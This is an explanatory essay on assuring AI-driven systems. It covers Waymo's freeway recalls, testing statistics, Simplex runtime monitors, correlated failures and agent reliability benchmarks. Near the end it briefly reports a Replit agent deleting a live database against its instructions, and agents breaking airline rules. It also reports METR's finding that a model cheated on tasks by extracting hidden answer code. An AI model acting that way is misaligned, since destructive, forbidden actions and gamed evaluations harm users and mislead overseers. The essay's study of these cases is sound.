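Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. Recent events show why its results on city streets can't substitute for freeway data.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles. One car drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five cars did the same on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. The software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then resumed it after updating the software in June.

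On 5 November three more cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The state barred Waymo from its freeways six days later. The company then stopped using freeways in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*) because of problems with closed freeway lanes and because the vehicles did not always stay stopped for police hand signals.

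Nobody was hurt on Route 101. But a fleet can have an outstanding average safety record and still handle one kind of road badly if that road makes up a small share of its miles. Suppose a company has driven 270 million miles in cities and 5 million on freeways, with no serious injuries on the freeways. The freeway record by itself rules out only serious-injury rates above 0.6 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate on Waymo's city streets.

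Weather widens the operating domain in the same way. None of the five places in the comparison gets much snow, so the tables contain no evidence about driving in it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that in May 2026 Waymo recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

Insurers have long had to price risks they have little experience with, and the paper on autonomous vehicle liability applies one of their methods, credibility weighting, to this problem. An actuary averages the customer's own record with broader data and gives the customer's record more weight as it grows. A company expanding from city streets onto freeways could similarly give its city record some weight at first and less as freeway miles accumulate. The company would still have to judge how alike the two kinds of driving are to decide how much weight the city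 record deserves.

### Thousands of cars with the same driver

The formula n = 3/p also assumes that the hours are independent, but hours driven by cars that run the same software are not. Seven cars running the same program drove between the same cones on the same day because each met much the same scene and made the same mistake. Seven different human drivers would probably not all have made that mistake.

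For common hazards this hardly matters, because thousands of cars meet thousands of different pedestrians and each encounter is a separate test. But when a hazard reaches the whole fleet at once, the number of cars makes almost no difference. In a city that has one ice storm a year, a fleet of 3,000 robot taxis would accumulate 30,000 car-years of driving in ten years but go through only ten storms. If none of those storms caused a fleet-wide failure, the company could be 95 per cent confident only that q, the chance of such a failure in the next storm, is below about 0.26, the solution of (1 − q)^10 = 0.05.

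Clustering also makes failures harder to absorb. A city's ambulances can get around one stranded car, but perhaps not around hundreds that stop at once. But a repair can also reach a whole fleet quickly. Waymo replaced its software for handling school buses on over 3,000 vehicles in 12 days, faster than any government could retrain 3,000 human drivers. The later incidents show that quick repairs still need checking.

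### Can simulation supply the missing miles?

Simulated cars can drive in storms and meet reckless drivers without hurting anyone, and testers can skip the uneventful miles. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles. Testers simulate 10,000 such moments, with different speeds and distances, and the car hits the pedestrian in 20 of them. The estimated rate for this kind of crash is

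1/100,000 × 20/10,000 = 2 per 100 million miles

On real roads, the car would have to drive 50 million miles, on average, before having one such crash. The simulated encounters last 15 seconds each and add up to less than 42 hours.

*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* takes this idea much further, estimating an accident rate from only 118 selected situations of 15 seconds each, about half an hour of driving. The method weights each situation by its importance and converts the passes and failures into crashes per mile. The calculation is quick because the weights substitute for driving that nobody did. If pedestrians step out three times as often as the testers assumed, the true rate of those crashes is three times their estimate. A situation that the selected cases don't represent, such as seven cars slipping between cones, adds nothing to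 the estimate.

Another approach is to simulate whole streams of traffic and let dangerous situations arise by themselves. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 such runs with the planning part of Autoware, an open-source driving program. The planner crashed about once every 240 miles, compared with about once every 540,000 miles for an average human driver. A rate that high probably indicates serious weaknesses, but the ratio of roughly 2,000 to one may not hold on real roads. The simulator gave the planner the exact position of everything around it, so perception errors like those in the Apollo lidar tests could not occur. The simulated drivers may also have been more or less dangerous than real ones, which would change the crash rate.

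Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many mistakes that kill people. This method can't reveal crashes that only the software would cause, because it tests only situations in which humans crashed.

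All of these results depend on how realistic the simulator is, which testers can check in several ways. They can recreate a recorded drive and see whether the software brakes where it braked on the road. To check the simulated sensors, they can give the network a real picture and a simulated picture of the same scene and compare its answers. To check the simulated traffic, they can compare its speeds, gaps and near misses with those in recordings of real streets. In 2023 Nico Montali and colleagues at Waymo turned this last check into a public competition. Each entry receives about a second of a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. It scores well if the real road users' behavior is a likely outcome among those versions.

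Recordings are an imperfect standard because they show only how people responded to the original car. If the simulated car brakes earlier, someone has to guess how the driver behind would have reacted, and in a near miss that guess may decide whether there is a crash. The best check is to predict a crash rate before release and compare it with the rate on the road afterwards. Waymo's 183 injury crashes are enough to do this for injuries in general, but its three serious ones allow only a rough comparison. Simulation is most needed for estimating deaths because the real record is so short, but that also means nobody can yet check those predictions.

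## Can the rest of the system make an unreliable AI component safe?

Engineers cannot yet show, with proofs or test records, that a component like the crossroads camera fails rarely enough for the strictest uses. They can instead assume it will fail and design the rest of the system so that its failures do no harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that critical systems containing AI should rely mainly on this approach.

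Engineers can't verify a trained network in the conventional way, because nobody understands its workings well enough. But a separate, simpler program, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard, only has to check the situation that has arisen. Engineers can verify the guard in the conventional way if they write it as conventional software.

For example, a drone flown by an AI might be safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can steer it back. The claim that the drone stays inside then depends on those two systems, whatever the AI does.

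Other researchers try to make the AI component itself trustworthy through better training and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome that work, but they don't count it as assurance until someone can justify a limit on how often the component fails. Their approach relies on showing that both the guard and whatever takes over when it intervenes are dependable.

### The Simplex design

The best-known design of this kind, Simplex, had nothing to do with AI at first. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory whose researchers had found a better way to run a process. The line manager refused to install it, because the last change to the control software had stopped production. Simplex was meant to let a factory try new software without having to trust it. It has three parts:

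1. an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has proved correct
2. a safety controller, which is simple and verified
3. a runtime monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge

The safety controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, so it doesn't have to do the advanced controller's job. In a car, it might only brake.

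Many times a second, the monitor calculates what state the advanced controller's next command would put the machine in, and checks whether the safety controller could still prevent an accident from there. If it could, the command goes through; otherwise the safety controller takes over immediately, while it still can. Provided the machine starts in a recoverable state and every accepted command leads to another one, the safety controller can always prevent an accident.

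Sha (2008) explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that engineers can tell whether the result of a complex controller's command is recoverable, even though often nobody can tell whether the command is correct. The monitor therefore only has to check that the result is recoverable. In demonstrations by Sha's team, a computer kept an upright pendulum balanced even when audience members were invited to put bugs into the advanced controller while it ran.

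Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

### The last safe moment

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres a second, about 45 miles an hour, towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback is to brake hard, which on a dry road takes 6 metres a second off the speed every second. Detecting the danger, handing over control and building up pressure in the brakes takes half a second in all. At speed v, with delay t and deceleration a, the car needs a distance of

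d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. Here that is 10 metres during the delay and 33 while braking, or 43 in total. If the monitor waits until the obstacle is 40 metres away, the fallback works exactly as designed and the car still hits the obstacle at 14 miles an hour.

The table gives the latest safe switching distance for other speeds and surfaces, assuming a deceleration of 4 on a wet road and 1 on ice.

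| Speed | Dry road | Wet road | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 13 m | 18 m | 55 m |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 43 m | 60 m | 210 m |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 90 m | 128 m | 465 m |

The road surface is part of the domain knowledge D, and the guarantee fails if the engineers assume the wrong surface. A monitor set for dry roads still switches at 43 metres when the road is wet, and the car then hits the obstacle at about 26 miles an hour.

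Engineers also have to allow for the worst thing the advanced controller might do before the fallback takes effect. If the controller can accelerate the car at 3 metres per second squared during the half-second delay, the switching distance on a dry road rises from 43 metres to 49. But engineers can't add a huge margin, because the car would then keep braking unnecessarily.

The calculation also limits the car's speed. If the monitor's sensor is guaranteed to detect an obstacle only within 60 metres, the car can't safely go faster than 24 metres a second (54 miles an hour) on a dry road.

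Braking in a straight line is an easy case because one formula describes every recoverable state. The recoverable states of an aircraft or a chemical plant are harder to describe because many quantities affect one another. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that how well engineers can describe these states limits how well they can design the switch.

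### A monitor that borrows from the network

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), including Sha, tried to make such a monitor less disruptive. They started from an earlier design in which a conventional program groups lidar points into obstacles. Its developers had proved that the program detects any obstacle tall enough for its distance, and this guarantee sets a maximum safe speed. If the learned driver does not respond to an obstacle the program has detected, the monitor brings the car to a full stop.

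This monitor has no information about lanes, so it also brakes for things beside the car's path. Bansal and colleagues therefore let it use the lane markings that the learned driver detects. Designers normally forbid this because a fault in the learned driver could then spread to the monitor. The researchers proved that the car still stays safe if obstacle detection is the only thing that fails, as long as neither lane detection nor obstacle detection feeds into the other.

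They then made the learned driver miss a parked obstacle in a simulator, with ten runs for each combination.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the earlier monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With the monitor that uses lanes | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both monitors stopped the car and it never finished its route. In a separate simulation, the monitor instead sent the obstacle's position to a different driving program, so that the program could plan a way round it. That car completed 29 of 39 routes.

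The proof applies only if the sensors work and every obstacle is stationary, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian walking into the road. It also allows lane detection and obstacle detection to share sensors and early processing, so a single fault could hide an obstacle and misplace the lane at the same time. Bansal and colleagues exclude that case from their guarantee, and their formulas show that the new monitor can then be riskier than the old one. Their experiment couldn't have revealed such a fault because the monitor always had good lidar data when the driver failed. They made the driver miss the obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road.

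### Storing every known mistake

Engineers can do better if they can list all of a network's mistakes in advance. This is possible for the networks that compress the collision-avoidance tables of ACAS X, because the tables give the right answer for every entry. Christensen and colleagues ran their networks on each entry and stored the entries the networks got wrong in a small lookup table. The combined system, which they call a safety net, checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

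They built safety nets for two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

| System | Entries the networks got right | Size of the networks | Size of the lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 99.65% | 3.2 MB | 1.5 MB |
| Climbs and descents | 97.77% | 1.4 MB | 221 MB |

Both fit into the memory of a current flight management computer. Even a poor network gives a correct system if the lookup table stores all its errors, so the quality of the networks affects only the size of the table. For climbs and descents, the networks needed 1.4 megabytes to cover nearly 98 per cent of the entries, and the rest took up more than 150 times as much. The researchers estimate that better encoding would reduce the total to about 20 megabytes.

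The guarantee covers only the entries in the table. The turning system rounds the other aircraft's direction to the nearest of 41 values, about nine degrees apart, so advice that is right for the rounded direction may be wrong for the real one. The simplified system also holds both aircraft at a single fixed speed. The full version for unmanned aircraft would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 54,000 in the simplified one, so a real safety net would be considerably larger. The city can't build a safety net for its camera because it has no table of all possible pictures with the right answers.

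### The arithmetic of layers

If engineers can't list the errors, they have to estimate how many get past the monitor. Suppose a learned component makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and its monitor misses one error in 1,000. A dangerous error then gets past both once in

1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 hours

But if the monitor misses one error in ten, because the same inputs defeat both, the result is

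1,000 × 10 = 10,000 hours

The system is still ten times safer than the component alone, but its hazard rate is a hundred times higher than the engineers would have calculated if they had assumed the failures were independent.

A monitor can pass its own tests and still miss many of the AI component's errors if both tend to fail in the same conditions. For example, a monitor might miss half of all obstacles in dense fog and one in 2,000 otherwise. If one obstacle in 1,000 appears in dense fog, the monitor's average miss rate is one in 1,000. But if a fifth of the component's errors also happen in dense fog, the monitor misses about a tenth of all the component's errors.

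Measuring how often a monitor misses the component's real errors takes a long time. By the rule for clean records, the monitor would have to catch 3,000 real errors without missing any before engineers could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. If the component makes one error per 1,000 hours, this would take 3 million hours of operation. Testers can create artificial errors, as Bansal and colleagues did, but then they also choose what the monitor receives when the component fails.

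Aircraft makers faced the same question when they began to install two or more separately written programs for one job. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected and the crew followed a backup procedure. Some other designs run three or more programs and use the output that most of them agree on. The benefit of both designs depends on the programs making different mistakes.

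In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

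Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. At those failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases if their failures had been independent. They actually failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several conditions in the specification depended on whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to check is to measure the angle at one of the points. If the points are in line, the angle is 180 degrees when that point lies between the other two and zero when it lies at an end. More than one student independently forgot one of these cases because they found the same part of the problem hard.

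Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs, and that separately written versions can still be worth having. Supporters of the method still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied that some of the criticism misdescribed what they had done. Butler and Finelli added in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at very high reliability, because it would have to run for too long.

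The same is probably true of neural networks, since two networks trained on similar pictures will both lack examples of whatever the pictures leave out. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under a robot taxi, which then dragged her several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included such a scene. They accept that several perception systems together are usually more reliable than one, but see no way to show how much more reliable they are in a particular case.

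The best protection is to make the monitor work on a different physical principle. Fog that blinds the crossroads camera doesn't affect a wire loop in the road. Engineers still have to look for anything the two share, such as a power cable whose failure would stop both. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists shared sensors, power, processors, memory and timing among the things that a safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough) must examine.

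### When the monitor has no view of its own

A monitor can easily check a planned path against a list of obstacles, but if a network made the list and left out a pedestrian, the monitor will approve a path through her. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that several published safety systems for self-driving cars have this weakness, because they check the car's actions against the same picture of the world that the car used to choose them.

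The network's own confidence score doesn't solve the problem either. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, who build AI systems for engineering and space operations, accept such scores in *GURU* (2026) as useful evidence but not as the safety check, because a network can report high confidence in a wrong answer under conditions it wasn't trained on.

Engineers can give the monitor its own lidar and a conventional detection program, but the result is crude. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose network recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while the monitor detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. They suggest borrowing an arrangement from nuclear power stations, where a limitation system between the normal controls and the emergency shutdown intervenes early and gently. In the car, this middle layer could use AI and change lanes to avoid the box. Nobody would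 have to prove it correct, because its purpose is to make emergency braking rare, and the safety claim would still depend on the emergency brake.

That claim covers only hazards the emergency system can detect. When Waymo's cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in May 2026, an emergency system that looked only for obstacles would have found the gap clear. It would have needed to know that the cones meant the lanes were closed, and lidar measures only their position. A police officer's hand signal poses the same problem. A road authority could broadcast closures to the cars so that a conventional program could check for them, but the system would then depend on someone reporting every closure correctly.

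### The human as fallback

Many developers leave such cases to a person, who has an independent view of the road and knows what cones mean. Uber did this when it tested self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce the official investigation's record of the sequence in which the car classified her.

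| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Other |
| 4.2 | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Unknown |
| 1.2 | Bicycle |

According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label, so it never detected that she was walking into the car's path. The car was going about 44 miles an hour, and by the figures in the braking example, the last safe moment to switch to a fallback was about 2.2 seconds before impact. The software registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited another second to brake because Uber's engineers had added that delay to prevent stops for false alarms.

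Uber was relying on the operator in the driver's seat. The car's inward-facing camera showed her looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact, and she began to steer only two hundredths of a second before the car hit. Volvo, the car's maker, had fitted an automatic emergency brake, but Uber's design disabled it whenever the self-driving system was on. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the brake active. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

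The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber had earlier cut the people in each car from two to one. The NTSB also criticised the company for doing too little about complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Parnas had warned about this too. Because of complacency, a human monitor, unlike most safety layers, can become less effective as the component improves.

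Later evidence from ordinary drivers points the same way. In April 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which drivers must supervise. In 211 of the crashes, the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. NHTSA studied only crashes, so its figures don't show how often drivers caught the system's mistakes. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported that year that it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

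Cars can warn drivers who stop paying attention. In another study that year, the Institute found that 14 people who were new to Autopilot responded quickly to its warnings, usually by nudging the steering wheel. The researchers cautioned that responding to the warnings did not necessarily make the drivers more attentive, since a driver can move the wheel without looking at the road.

Attentive people make mistakes too. In January 1989 the left engine of a British Midland airliner broke a fan blade and smoke entered the cabin. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the pilots shut down the right engine because smoke would have pointed to it in the earlier models they knew. Several instruments correctly indicated the left engine. The left engine later failed, and 47 people died in the crash. The Waymo worker who wrongly told a car in Austin that no school bus was in view had also been asked directly.

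A car that detects its own difficulty can ask the driver to take over and stop by itself if she doesn't respond, so her inattention need not be fatal. In Tempe the software gave no such warning until it was too late to stop. When the car doesn't detect its own error, the driver has to notice the danger unprompted. If she takes two seconds to notice it instead of the monitor's half-second, the last safe moment at 67 miles an hour comes 135 metres from the obstacle instead of 90.

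## How predictable are language models and AI agents?

The camera at the crossroads gives the same answer whenever it receives the same picture, so its developers can reproduce its mistakes. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, often gives different answers to the same question. Developers also run language models as agents, which take many actions in a row using tools such as a web browser or a database. To design a fallback for an agent, engineers need to know how often it fails and whether it fails on the same tasks each time.

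### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. The model calculates a score zᵢ for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is a setting called the temperature. If two tokens score 2 and 1 and no other comes close, the first has a 73 per cent chance of being picked at T = 1 and an 88 per cent chance at T = 0.5. The software picks a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. At temperature zero it always takes the highest-scoring token, which removes this source of chance. Users of many newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can't change the temperature.

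Even at temperature zero, a language model can give different answers to the same question, because rounding makes a total depend slightly on the order of the additions. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab found that a typical pass through a language model contains no addition whose order depends on which parallel processor finishes first (reported in Willison, 2025). The unpredictable timing of these processors, which many engineers assumed was why the order varied, is therefore not the main cause.

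They traced the variation to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the group, which depends on how many people are using the service at that moment, affects how the program splits up its sums. This can change the rounding slightly, and when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one scores higher. The chosen token then becomes part of the model's input, so the rest of the answer can differ too.

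He's team put one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. When the team rewrote the underlying routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This change slows inference. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), by Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, puts the overhead at about 34 per cent.

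The wording of a request can also change how an agent behaves. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) gives the example of two customers who want the same thing, but one writes "cancel my subscription" and the other "end my plan". An agent may handle one request correctly and the other wrongly. Fixing the model's arithmetic doesn't help here, because the model receives two different inputs.

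### Repeatable but still unpredictable

Without randomness, a language model is deterministic, but like the camera network it can still be unpredictable, because its developers can't say how it will answer a question worded in a way they haven't tested.

Suppose nurses ask a model the same question about a dose in 1,000 different ways. With random sampling, the model might answer wrongly 2 per cent of the time, whatever the wording. Without sampling, it might always be wrong on 20 of the wordings and always right on the other 980. In both cases the average error rate is 2 per cent, and developers who try 50 of the wordings once each have about a 36 per cent chance of seeing no errors.

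Repeatability still helps engineers reproduce a failure while they look for its cause. It also means that a model that answers an exact question correctly will keep doing so until someone changes the model. But if the answer is wrong, a nurse who repeats her question to check it will get the same answer, which may wrongly convince her that it is correct.

### Success on every attempt

Benchmarks usually report an average success rate, which doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. Two agents could each average 60 per cent on the same ten tasks, even if one always completes the same six and the other has a 60 per cent chance of completing each task on every attempt.

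| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 60% | 99% |
| Success on all five attempts | 60% | 8% |

Researchers write the last measure as pass^k. If an agent completes task t with probability p_t, and there are N tasks, then

pass^k = (1/N) Σ (p_t)^k

The middle row shows pass@k, which suits a programmer who can generate five solutions and keep one that passes the tests. Pass^k is the relevant measure for an agent that acts on its own, because each customer or patient gets one attempt and every attempt needs to work. Agent A is also easier to make safe, since engineers can find the four tasks it fails and give them to a person.

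Real agents fall between these two. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the California nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, reports OpenAI's GPT-5's results on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always completed about a third of them, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of completing each task in the mixed group, it would succeed on half of all attempts but complete only 34 per cent of the tasks six times in a row.

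### A hundred steps

Suppose the city asks an agent to enter new signal timings at 100 junctions before a street festival, and the agent gets each junction right 99 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

An agent needs a success rate of 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.9 per cent, at each step to have a 90 per cent chance of completing a 100-step job without error. The table shows how the chance of an error-free job depends on the number of steps.

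| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This arithmetic, which critics often use to argue that agents can't do long jobs, is too pessimistic because it assumes that no error is ever corrected. If the agent rereads each entry and corrects nine errors in ten, its error rate per junction falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and its chance of getting all 100 right rises from 37 to 90 per cent. But if it also spoils one correct entry in 100 while checking, its error rate is about 1.1 per cent, slightly worse than without checking. Agents that write software can run tests on it, and for some programs a computer can check a proof of correctness. Other mistakes can't be repaired. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted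 a live database although its instructions forbade it.

Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose each job covers 100 junctions, and in one job out of 100 the agent confuses seconds with tenths of a second and gets every junction wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes. Its average error rate per junction is still 1 per cent, but it completes 99 per cent of its jobs perfectly, instead of the 37 per cent expected if errors were independent. The failed job is much worse, because all 100 junctions are wrong at once. A second copy of the same model may also confuse the units, just as Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes while working independently.

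An agent's errors can cause further errors because it reads its earlier actions and notes before each new step. If it writes down the wrong unit in one step, for example, it will probably use that unit in the next. Testers can't calculate an agent's success rate on a long job from its error rate on single steps unless they also know how often it recovers and how its errors cluster, so they have to run the whole job.

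### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both now have successors. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In the second, τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative and can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because others had found errors in the rest.

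Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also gave the agents five rewordings of each task, made their tools fail 20 per cent of the time, and changed details such as the format of dates. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was.

The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The score is designed not to measure ability, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent.

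Rabanser and colleagues found that, over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which they scored by combining consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured customer-service tasks may make consistent behaviour easier. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents usually chose the same kinds of action on every attempt, but in a different order.

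Most models handled tool failures well. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, and how much varied greatly from model to model. This is an unusual weakness by the standards of conventional engineering, where a broken connection is more serious than a change in wording.

The results on confidence were mixed, and they matter for anyone who wants an agent to ask for help. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80 per cent of the tasks for which it reports 80 per cent confidence. Recent models, especially Claude models, were noticeably better calibrated. But an agent that succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks and reports 70 per cent confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated, and its reports don't help a supervisor choose which tasks to check. The agents' ability to give higher confidence to the tasks they got right generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got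 worse in some of the newest models.

Violations of the airline's rules, such as changing a booking without permission, were also much less common with recent models. Most of the remaining violations were wrong charges or refunds. Another language model judged these violations, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it can make mistakes. They also tested the models on each benchmark with only one set of supporting software, and better software might make the same models more reliable.

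Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that always succeeds is also consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Until models are perfect, two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as A and B in the table, so greater capability alone does not guarantee consistency. The researchers also think the reliability an agent needs depends on who checks its work. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks may be useful to a programmer who reviews everything it writes, but unacceptable if nobody does.

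### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, nearly all of them in software, and records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks six times each, and METR fits a curve relating their success rate to the time people needed. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon is always shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from METR's data as of October 2026.

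| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

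If an agent made fatal errors at a constant rate, its chance of finishing a task of length t would be e^(−λt), and its 50 per cent horizon would always be about 3 times its 80 per cent horizon. The measured ratios are higher, so length is only part of what makes a task hard for these models. They fail some fairly short tasks and complete some very long ones. The measured ratios are probably inflated, though, because METR's estimates of how long people need for each task are uncertain. METR (2026) expects this uncertainty to make the 80 per cent horizons too short and the best models' 50 per cent horizons too long.

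Safety-critical work needs a success rate far above 80 per cent, but METR gives no 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Testers would need about 300 independent successes without a failure to show a 99 per cent success rate with 95 per cent confidence, and METR's suite has only 228 tasks of all lengths. Guesses from the existing data differ widely. For Mythos Preview, assuming a constant error rate that matches the 50 per cent horizon gives a 99 per cent horizon of about 15 minutes, while extending a curve of METR's type through the model's 50 and 80 per cent horizons gives three or four minutes.

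Time horizons are growing fast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the best 50 per cent horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software looked much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. A month later, Mythos Preview exceeded 17 hours.

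The 80 per cent horizon has kept pace with the 50 per cent horizon over the whole period, though not at every step. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 and the 80 per cent horizon by only 1.4. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, both grew nearly fourfold. METR finds the two trends very similar and expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow them.

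This seems to contradict the Princeton study because the two groups measure different things. METR's 80 per cent horizon is an average over tasks, so a model can extend it without becoming more consistent on the tasks that remain difficult. METR's tasks also have clear success criteria, and an agent can often test its own work as it goes, which is harder on the open web. Agents are quickly becoming more dependable on a given software job, but people keep moving them on to harder jobs, where they are inconsistent again.

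Newer models have been harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with its standard software. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50 per cent horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust, and it thinks the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

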